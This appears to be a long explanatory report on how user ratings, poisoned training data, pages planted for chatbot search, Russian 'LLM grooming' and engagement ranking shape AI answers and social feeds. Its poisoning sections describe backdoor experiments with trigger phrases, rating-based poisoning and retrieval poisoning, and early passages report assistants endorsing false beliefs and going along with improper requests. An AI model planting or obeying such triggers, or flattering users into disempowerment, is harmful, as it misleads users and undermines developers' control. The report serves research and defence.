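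Among more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

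One reason may be that a rating records how someone feels at the time. In some conversations, people who had sent personal messages written by Claude later said they regretted it and that the words had not felt like their own. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude endorsed kept believing them, so collecting ratings later would not always help.

The classifier measured only the potential for harm, and in most cases nobody could confirm that harm had occurred. Some people may sincerely want an assistant to decide for them. The users who rated their conversations were not a random sample. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during the year, but Sharma and colleagues could not rule out that different people had started leaving ratings.

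People also give feedback during a conversation, by thanking the assistant or complaining. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such comments in two public collections of conversations. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen requests. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising models for going along with improper requests, and some using praise to coax a model into breaking its rules. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward some that went along with improper requests.

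Complaints may be more useful, because users often say what was wrong. Liu and colleagues gave a stronger model the original answer and the user's complaint, and had it write a better answer for training. Training on these answers helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. In one of the collections, the requests that led to praise were also the clearest and most detailed, so praise sometimes reflects good work on a demanding task.

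Votes from users also determine rankings on public leaderboards, which companies cite when they promote new models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site turns their votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader, and found that two were enough in a set of about 57,000. Those two votes were unusually influential and the leading models were almost tied, so removing two votes at random would rarely change the leader. But a company can advertise a first place that depends on two people's votes, and anyone who wanted to change the leader could try to supply the deciding votes.

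## Planted content: poisoned data and propaganda written for chatbots

The teenager who filled the Scots Wikipedia with mistakes did not mean to mislead anyone, but other people deliberately write misleading text for machines. Data poisoning means planting content in training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can publish documents and wait for developers to collect them, or rate a chatbot's answers dishonestly if its developer trains on users' ratings. A propagandist can also bypass training by publishing pages for a chatbot to find when it searches the web.

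Planted documents and ratings have no effect until a developer trains a model on them, which may be months later, but the effect can then last as long as people use that model. A planted web page can affect a chatbot's answers within a day, but only while the chatbot still finds the page.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier experiments had planted hidden behaviours in models by controlling 0.1% of the training data. If an attacker's influence depended on their share of the data, poisoning a large model would take an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether it does depend on that share.

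Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set. Each document contained an ordinary passage followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger. In this case, the model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

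They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *T* tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability of token *t* given the tokens before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

If each token were equally likely to be any of 50 options, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

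Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training set. Suppose instead that an attacker needed a fixed share *s* of a training set of *D* tokens, using documents of $\ell$ tokens each. The number of documents would be

$$n = \frac{sD}{\ell}$$

If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training tokens, at 1,680 tokens per document, the 13-billion-parameter model would require about 155,000 documents. Olmo 3, whose main pretraining stage used about 5.9 trillion tokens, would require about 3.5 million. Models would then become harder to poison as they grow. If the number instead stays near 250, one person with a text generator could produce enough documents, and a larger training set would only give that person more places to publish them. However, the largest model in the experiment was small by 2026 standards, so 250 is not a measured figure for current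 systems.

Extra clean text probably does so little because it doesn't contradict the planted documents. Nobody else uses the trigger phrase, so ordinary text contains no examples of what should follow it. On the forum in the earlier example, by contrast, all the posts were about the same question, so the newcomer's 240 posts would have mattered less if everyone else had posted more. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

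The image generators that Friedrich and colleagues trained responded instead to the share of unsafe pictures. The two experiments used different kinds of models, but the contrast makes sense if ordinary pictures also shape a generator's response to the same prompts. A small group may therefore find it much easier to add one odd behaviour to a model than to change its general behaviour.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other set-ups. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They also trained two existing chat models further, using planted examples that taught them to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For one of them, raising the number of clean examples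 from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Answering harmful requests is more dangerous than producing gibberish, but the attacker would need access to data that a company or its contractors prepare, and getting that access is harder than publishing a web page.

### From a published page to a finished model

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. A real attacker's pages would first have to make it into that data, and most pages do not. Olmo 3's cleaning steps kept about one document in 26. If planted pages survived at the average rate, an attacker would need to publish about 6,500 for 250 to remain. Pages that end in random tokens would probably survive less often than average, and fluent pages more often. A filter for near-copies would keep only one page from each group of very similar ones.

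Wikipedia may be a more direct way to plant content in training data, because most developers want its text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Manipulating that much would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set, which is far more than 250 documents.

A backdoor also has to survive the rest of training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Earlier work suggests that similar backdoors can, but it covered only models with up to 7 billion parameters. Nobody has yet publicly demonstrated the whole attack on a commercial chatbot, from planted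 web page to sabotaged product.

The gibberish behaviour was also very narrow. It would affect users only if the trigger appeared in their prompts, and it is little help in estimating how many documents it would take to change a model's account of the war in Ukraine. The evidence suggests that the volume of text matters for opinions of that kind. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked language models about China's government and leaders. The models gave more positive answers in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

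Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, discusses the same study as evidence that state control of the media affects models through their training data. A government that publishes heavily and silences its critics increases the amount of favourable text and reduces the amount of critical text, so it does not need a trigger phrase to influence a model.

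### Text meant to spoil AI training

Some people plant bad text because they object to AI, or to companies that copy their websites without permission. Nepenthes, a free program that appeared in January 2025, leads crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages, which a website's owner can fill with nonsense. Poison Fountain, a project from January 2026, asks website owners to direct crawlers to code with subtle errors. Its organisers told the news site The Register that they worked in the AI industry and considered the technology a threat to humanity.

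These contributors are zealous, but there is no good public evidence that either project has made a commercial model worse. Developers can filter out babble fairly easily. Subtly faulty code is harder to detect, but the 250-document result does not show that a few hundred pages of it would do much damage. The documents in that experiment all trained the model to give one response to one phrase, whereas thousands of unrelated errors have no common pattern for a model to learn, and a great deal of working code contradicts them. The share of bad code would probably matter more than the number of pages, as with the unsafe pictures. The traps may still waste crawler operators' time and money, which is part of their purpose.

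### Votes that change a model for everyone

Someone who cannot get documents into a training set may still be able to influence a model by rating its answers. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated a user with no special access who prompted a model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, and gave it a thumbs-up whenever it did. They trained the model on 200 of these ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. After training, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%.

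Here too, the number of planted items mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial headlines, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without them. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback is about other subjects and so does not cancel the attack.

Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the danger, though. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model mostly gave its original answers. In a preliminary test with half of 10,000 ratings poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained false information. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions after just 200 poisoned ratings. The model could already write the code both safely and unsafely, so the ratings only had to change which version it produced more often.

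The experiment assumed that a developer trains directly on users' votes and lets one person cast hundreds of them on the same subject. The models had 7 billion parameters, and the effect was much weaker with another common training method. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' votes, so that part of the setup is realistic, but companies generally don't publish how they screen votes. Limiting the number of votes per user would remove much of an attacker's advantage.

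### Pages written for a chatbot's search

Many chatbots now search the web before answering. The software retrieves a few pages and the model writes its answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A planted page can therefore influence an answer if it is among those few pages, even if most of the web contradicts it.

In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology journalists by their hot-dog eating. The page put the reporter first and cited a championship that did not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Training a model on a new page takes much longer than a day, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page through a web search.

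*PoisonedRAG* (2025) reports a more systematic laboratory test, in which planting five texts per question in a database of millions made a system give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The open web is a harder target, because a planted page has to rank well in search results.

The hot-dog page had no competition because nobody else had written about its subject. Researchers call such a gap a data void. Propagandists can create one by inventing a detail so specific that only their own pages mention it. Lawfare describes false stories of Ukrainian corruption that named particular luxury hotels and villas. When NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about these stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

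Breaking news also creates a temporary void. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that during the 2026 US midterm elections, a fake video linked to Russia accused a Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct. The video appeared the day after early voting began, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims.

Advertisers also want to influence chatbots. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) counts more than 50 companies that sell "generative engine optimisation", which means getting content into AI answers. Governments can use many of the same techniques to promote a war.

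### The Pravda network and the data-void reply

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites run from Moscow. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the network has 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably aimed mainly at AI systems rather than human readers. This tactic is called "LLM (large language model) grooming".

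In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33.5% of their answers, rejected the claims in 48.2%, and given no clear verdict in 18.2%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions or its scoring rules. They also argued that it had used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and had counted some claims as repeated even though the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. NewsGuard counted clear rejections separately, so this last problem could only affect answers that fell between clearly rejecting a claim and plainly repeating it. A 2024 NewsGuard audit had a category for answers that repeated a false claim but urged caution.

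In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. In four of those 34, the chatbot used the site to support the claim, and in about a third of the others it treated the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

The chatbots cited Pravda sites only when answering narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, and never for the three questions about famous false claims that reputable outlets had already debunked. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because they had found little else, and that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of questions.

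That is good evidence against the idea that Pravda has contaminated the models' general knowledge, but weaker evidence against manipulation. A network that wanted to influence chatbots would do best on subjects nobody else covered, and that is where the citations appeared. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a data void deliberately, so a void and manipulation can both help explain the citations.

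### What later audits measured

Several organisations have since run their own tests. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked chatbots 300 questions in five languages and counted how often the answers contained material from sources tied to the Russian state. *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, examines how five models handled claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the group, and the European Union has sanctioned it.

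In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. They asked about each story twice, once with a neutral question and once with a question that assumed the story was true. One story blamed Ukraine for shelling a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had hit. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots challenged the question.

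For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately asked two models the hardest questions, those about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered.

The largest audit appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe it in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda*. Their software generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine, then put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

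| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda claims | 33.5% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, mostly on narrow claims | 5% supported the claim |
| ISD | 300 in five languages | 18% contained Russian state-linked material |
| Miller, for Demos | Claims by one sanctioned group | 16.6% served the group's aim |
| NPR | 30 on recent false stories | About 75% rejected the story |
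| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 from propaganda and news | Under 10% agreed with propaganda |

### Why the results range from 5% to 70%

An audit's result depends on which questions its designers ask. If questions of type *q* make up a share $w_q$ of the test, and a chatbot repeats false claims in a share $p_q$ of its answers to them, the overall rate is

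$$R = \sum_q w_q p_q$$

A chatbot might repeat false claims for 70% of questions about data voids and 2% of all others. Its overall rate would then depend on the mix of questions. It would be 70% on a test made up entirely of questions about data voids, 36% on a test with equal numbers of each type, and about 2.1% for users who ask about a data void once in every thousand questions.

The measured rates fit this pattern. GDI asked only about data voids and got by far the highest figure. Greene and Shapiro found that answers agreed with propaganda less than 10% of the time even when the questions came from propaganda, and even less often when they came from ordinary news. The wording of the questions also matters. ISD found Russian state-linked sources in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to draw out pro-Russian views, but in just over 10% of answers to neutral ones. flyingpenguin's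 blog post *Haversack of RAG* complains that the Demos report's questions were leading.

The audits also count different things. Besides the 16.6% of answers that served the sanctioned group's aim, Demos found another 30.9% that used the group's claims without warning that the source was illegitimate. Demos could therefore have reported 17% or 48% from the same 3,000 answers. The remaining 52% refuted the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

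GDI counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot said where it came from and added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large, a French model, did so in 48%. As a share of all answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral, well below the headline figure of 70%.

NPR counted an answer as a failure if it was partly right and partly wrong, so a 75% success rate does not mean that the chatbots endorsed a quarter of the stories. For example, Meta AI's answer presented a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real journalism, but its sixth paragraph included a warning that Meta AI could not find official confirmation. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

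Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it was too small. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because a small test is as likely to come out too low as too high unless its questions push the result one way. Alyukov and colleagues got one of the lowest rates with only 13 questions. The preprint of Greene and Shapiro's study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), also criticises earlier audits for not explaining how they chose their questions, which is a better explanation for high figures.

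Results from larger samples deserve more confidence. NPR collected 180 chatbot answers, which would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if they were independent. But the answers covered only 15 stories, and if all the chatbots tended to succeed or fail on the same ones, the margin would be closer to 22 points. Repeating a question shows how consistent a chatbot is, but not how it handles other subjects. This is much less of a problem with 6,000 questions.

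The audits also used different models on different dates, so their results do not form a trend. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that by September 2025 the chatbots no longer declined to answer its questions. Web search had given them newer information, but also more unreliable sources.

Greene and Shapiro offer the best available estimate for typical questions about Ukraine, while GDI's result is a reasonable guide to how badly chatbots can do on an obscure one. None of these audits used a sample of the questions people actually ask. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish summaries of how people use their chatbots. Without such data, nobody can calculate how often users see planted claims.

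### Intent, search engines and blocked sites

Demos also presents evidence that the sanctioned group designed its websites for AI. On 98% of the pages Demos checked, the settings put no limit on how much text AI crawlers could extract. Many ordinary websites allow this too, so it is weak evidence of intent. The group's content also appeared at 437 different links across a cluster of related sites, which could make one source look like many to human readers and ordinary search engines as well as to chatbots.

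Chatbots may still be an improvement on search engines. NPR compared how often chatbots, search engines and the AI summaries above search results failed to challenge a false story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories, whereas Google's debunked most of them.

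GDI tested blocking known propaganda sites as a remedy, using Claude and a list of 191 sites. Without the list, sites on it appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to mean anything.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia's defence ministry said it had, and GDI says it had not. GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, and the answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Journalists rarely report that a village has not fallen, so removing the false pages may leave a chatbot with nothing accurate to find. According to NPR, research by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and colleagues suggests that adding fact-checking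 articles to training data can greatly improve models' answers.

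## How engagement ranking multiplies the weight of active users

A planted web page influences people only if a chatbot finds and repeats it, but anyone on social media can influence what others see just by liking, replying and sharing. Active users have more influence than people who only read because of engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely users are to react to them. X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so it offers the clearest view of how this works.

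### How a feed scores posts

When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the software collects a few thousand candidate posts. According to X, some come from accounts the person follows and others from a search of the whole network. A model then makes about sixty predictions for each post, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code X released in August 2026, explains. Most are probabilities, such as the chance that this viewer will like the post, reply to it or report it. The score of post *m* for viewer *u* is a weighted sum of these predictions:

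$$\text{score}(u,m) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,m)$$

Here $w_a$ is the weight of action *a*. After some adjustments, the software sorts the posts by score, keeps the top 50 and shows about 35 of them. The viewer's next actions join the record that the model uses for later predictions.

Researchers told Engadget that an earlier release, in January, revealed too little to be useful. The August release added the working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them, including these:

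| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark as "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Suppose the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.05% chance of marking it "not interested". These contribute 0.025, 0.05, 0.02 and −0.0216, for a score of about 0.073. The reply adds twice as much to the score as the like, though it is only a fifth as likely.

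The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts. X added a note explaining this the next day, after some people had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The predicted probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so reports would barely affect the score without a large weight.

Platforms often change their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* pointed out in 2023. A reply then counted for as much as 27 retweets on Twitter, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Facebook once gave emoji reactions extra weight but later cut it. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that by early December 2026 X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and changed the weight of "not interested" to −55.72. That penalty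 grew in absolute terms but fell relative to a like, from 86 times its weight to 79 times.

### Where active users gain

People who post more supply more of the posts that the system ranks. X limits this advantage within a single feed by lowering the score of each additional post from the same author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones eventually keep about 25%. Eight equally good posts from one person count about 3.5 times as much as one post. Eight people who each post the same opinion once avoid this reduction, although a later step may spread out very similar posts.

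People who react more also cast more implicit votes. Someone who reads a hundred posts without reacting leaves a record too, but it is weak evidence of which posts they preferred. X does count reading time, at 0.004 per second in its published weights. Ten seconds of expected reading adds 0.04 to a post's score, less than a 1% chance of a reply adds.

Actual likes matter as well as predicted ones, because they affect which posts become candidates. Mick reports that a post's first like and its 32nd each open another route to people who do not follow the author. X also shows strangers some new posts from smaller accounts, chosen partly by their early likes. A few dozen people who react quickly can therefore affect what a much larger audience sees.

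Some of that audience will follow the author, whose later posts then become candidates for their feeds. X also leaves the scores of original posts from followed accounts unchanged, but multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75.

### How ten people can outvote ninety

Suppose a feed shows 100 users the same posts in the same order. Ten users hold an extreme view, and each has a 0.5 probability of liking a post that supports it. The other 90 are moderates, who each have a 0.05 probability of liking a post they agree with. Nobody likes a post that supports the other group's view.

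If everyone sees both posts, the extreme one will get 10 × 0.5 = 5 likes on average and the moderate one 90 × 0.05 = 4.5. The extreme post ranks first, although nine in ten users agree with the moderate one. Chance could easily reverse such a narrow lead, but the lead can also grow if it holds.

Suppose nine more groups of 100 people visit, and only half of each group scrolls to the second post. The extreme post gains another 5 likes from each group, while the moderate one gains 2.25. After all ten groups, the expected totals are 50 and about 25. An 11% lead has become a two-to-one lead, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Ranking posts by likes per view would prevent this, because 5% of the extreme post's viewers liked it, compared with 4.5% of the moderate post's viewers.

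X predicts probabilities for each viewer separately, so it would put the moderate post first for anyone it could identify as a moderate. The extreme post can still win when the model is unsure. If the model thinks that a viewer has a probability *q* of belonging to the extreme group, the extreme post ranks first when

$$0.5\,q > 0.05\,(1-q)$$

The extreme post ranks first whenever *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. For a new user with no history, the best estimate of *q* is the group's share of all users, which is 10%, so the extreme post comes first. The moderate post ranks first only when the model's estimate that the viewer is a moderate is at least about 91%.

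Negative reactions could reverse this result. With X's August weights, the extreme post's lead for a new user is 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.045) = 0.0025 points. An extra chance of about 1 in 17,000 that the user would mark the extreme post "not interested" would cancel that lead. Moderates who use the button can therefore offset a minority's enthusiasm, but those who just scroll past have much less effect. Zealous users can also press the button on posts they oppose. X limits this by counting these clicks only when the post appeared in the person's home feed. The clicks also mainly affect recommendations to people with similar habits.

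### A model of likes and truth

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models what happens when many people with a range of views use such a system. These people want to know a fact, such as how beneficial a vaccine is. Each person starts with a belief, and each news item contains an estimate. The beliefs and the estimates each form a bell curve around the truth.

People can see which side an item is on before they click, and most prefer their own side. They are also more likely to click on items near the top. After reading an item, they may "highlight" it, meaning like or share it, but only if it is close to their own belief. In the simplest version of the model, a person whose belief is *z* standard deviations from the centre highlights such an item with probability

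$$p(z) = 1 - e^{-z^2/2}$$

This is 0 for someone exactly at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 point, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η, where η (the Greek letter eta) is the extra weight the platform gives to highlights. The expected popularity of an item at position *y* is then roughly proportional to

$$1 + \eta\,\mu(y)$$

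where $\mu(y)$ measures how often the people who click on such an item highlight it. Suppose readers highlight a central item 2% of the time and an extreme one 10% of the time. If η is 0, the two are equally popular. If η is 100, their popularity is in the ratio 3 to 11, so the extreme item moves up the list and more people click on it, including moderates.

Germano and colleagues show that raising η increases engagement (total clicks and highlights), misinformation (the average distance between the items people click on and the truth) and polarization (the gap between what the two sides read). In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased average misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarization from 1.8 to 2.8. They call this "crowding out the truth". Their proof assumes that an item's average rank falls in a straight line as its expected popularity rises, and their simulations support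 this assumption.

The result for misinformation also depends on the model's assumption that beliefs and news are both centred on the truth, which makes anyone far from the middle wrong by definition. If most people were mistaken and a committed minority was right, giving likes extra weight could bring readers closer to the truth.

Germano and colleagues tested the model using Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of January 2018, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. In Italian surveys, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. After the update, the share of the first group who placed themselves outside the political centre rose by about 5 percentage points relative to the second, from a base of 36%. In American surveys, the share of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4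 to 7 points relative to users of other social media.

This fits the model but does not isolate the effect of η, because the update also made feeds more personal. The Italian survey did not record who used Facebook. Italy also held an election in March 2018, but excluding the months before it did not weaken the result. Hostility between party supporters rose in Italy too. The paper's text gives that increase as about 0.9 standard deviations, but the figures in its table imply about 0.12.

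### The engagement tax

A platform that wants more engagement will choose a high η, even if this leaves users worse informed. Germano and colleagues propose an "engagement tax", which would charge the platform an amount τ (tau) for every highlight. The platform would then maximise

$$\Pi = \text{ENG}(\eta) - \tau H(\eta)$$

where ENG is total engagement and *H* is the number of highlights. This is a Pigouvian tax, like a tax on pollution, since it charges a company for harm that falls on others. A government could count likes without deciding which posts are true or telling the platform how to rank them. It could also charge more for political or health posts, though someone would then have to classify the posts.

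Germano and colleagues conclude that the platform would lower η as the tax rose. Their equations imply a more abrupt change. Each person in the model clicks on exactly one item, so total clicks always equal the number of people, *N*, and the platform's objective becomes

$$\Pi = N + (1-\tau)\,H(\eta)$$

If τ is below 1, the platform still does best by making η as large as possible, so a small tax would raise money without changing the ranking. If τ is above 1, the platform does best by setting η to zero. It would respond gradually only if something else entered its calculation, such as advertisers who dislike extreme content. Germano and colleagues mention this possibility but do not build it into the tax.

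A platform could also respond by personalising its feeds more, which is another way to raise engagement. Germano and colleagues suggest that regulators might have to control both.

### Adding personalization and human participants

Germano and Gómez also worked on a second model. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) tested this model on people. The model sorts users and articles into five political positions, from strongly left to strongly right. Left, centre and right users each see their own ranking. A click or highlight counts fully in the ranking for the user's own group, but only 1 − λ as much in the other two. If λ (lambda) is 0, everyone sees the same list. If it is 1, each group's ranking counts only clicks and highlights from that group.

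The researchers first tested their assumptions on 432 Americans. For each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), participants saw ten articles about a single event in random order and chose one to read. They then said whether they would like or share it on social media. Moving an article up one place made people about 9% more likely to click on it. At that rate, the top article gets about 2.2 times as many clicks as an equally appealing one in tenth place. People also preferred articles that matched their views. About half of those with strong views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of the rest.

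In the main experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed in response to their choices. Some rankings ignored highlights and were the same for everyone (η and λ both 0). Others gave highlights a very large weight (η = 100) and were fully personalised (λ = 1). The researchers ran each version three times per topic, with about 250 people in each run.

Under the second version, left- and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. For right-leaning users, strongly right-wing articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, while centrist articles fell from 2.4 to 5.5. What people read became more extreme on all four topics, though the increase was not statistically significant for climate change. The gap between left and right readers grew on every topic except gender policies.

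The experiment changed personalization and highlights at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In simulations based on the first group's behaviour, personalization alone increased polarization more than highlights alone did, and increased extremism by at least as much. The statistical tests treated each click as independent, but people in the same run influenced one another through the ranking. With three runs per topic, the evidence is therefore weaker than the hundreds of clicks suggest. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on and did not test whether their opinions changed.

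The weight on highlights was also unusually large. A click with a highlight counted 101 times as much as a click alone. In X's August weights, a predicted repost counted 2.5 times as much as a predicted click on the post, and a copied link 50 times as much. In the simulations, smaller highlight weights (η) also made reading more extreme, but by less.

### If extreme users were no more active

Germano and colleagues also solved their model for the case in which everyone is equally likely to highlight an item close to their own belief. The table shows how the results change:

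| Change to the ranking | Extreme users react more | Everyone reacts equally |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on likes and shares | Engagement, misinformation and polarization rise | Engagement rises, misinformation and polarization fall |
| More personalization | Engagement and polarization rise, misinformation barely changes | Engagement and polarization rise |

When everyone reacts equally, likes gather around the centre because most people are there. Giving likes more weight then helps users find good information, and an engagement tax would do harm. Germano and colleagues think this may apply to entertainment, product reviews and other non-political subjects. They cite a study of 10 million Facebook users in which shares of political news clustered at the two ideological extremes, while shares of sports and entertainment did not.

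Personalization increases polarization in both cases because people still prefer to click on content from their own side, so making likes count for less would not remove that effect.

The share of users the extreme group needs to win also depends on how much more active its members are than moderates. In the 100-user example, they were ten times as likely as moderates to like a congenial post, so they could win with just over 9% of the users. If the probabilities were 0.5 for extreme users and 0.35 for moderates, closer to what participants told D'Ignazi and colleagues, the extreme group would need about 41%. But the researchers paid participants and asked each of them directly whether they would like or share an article. On a real feed, indifferent moderates can keep scrolling, so the gap in activity may be wider.

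## What audits and field experiments on social feeds have found

Researchers have tested on real platforms whether engagement ranking favours hostile and extreme posts, and whether those posts change anyone's mind. Some run audits, comparing the posts that two rankings would show the same person. Others run field experiments, changing people's feeds for days or months and then measuring what they think and do.

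Studies of social feeds often report results in standard deviations (SD) because they measure outcomes on different scales. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile, and one of 0.5 SD to about the 69th.

### What Twitter's algorithm added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated tweets from both lists in random order.

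The tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 SD), and were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (by 0.24 SD each). Of the political tweets it selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. People also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection, by 0.17 SD.

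The algorithm's feed left people thinking worse of their political opponents, even though it included more of them. Opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 11% in the chronological feed, while the share from the user's own side barely changed.

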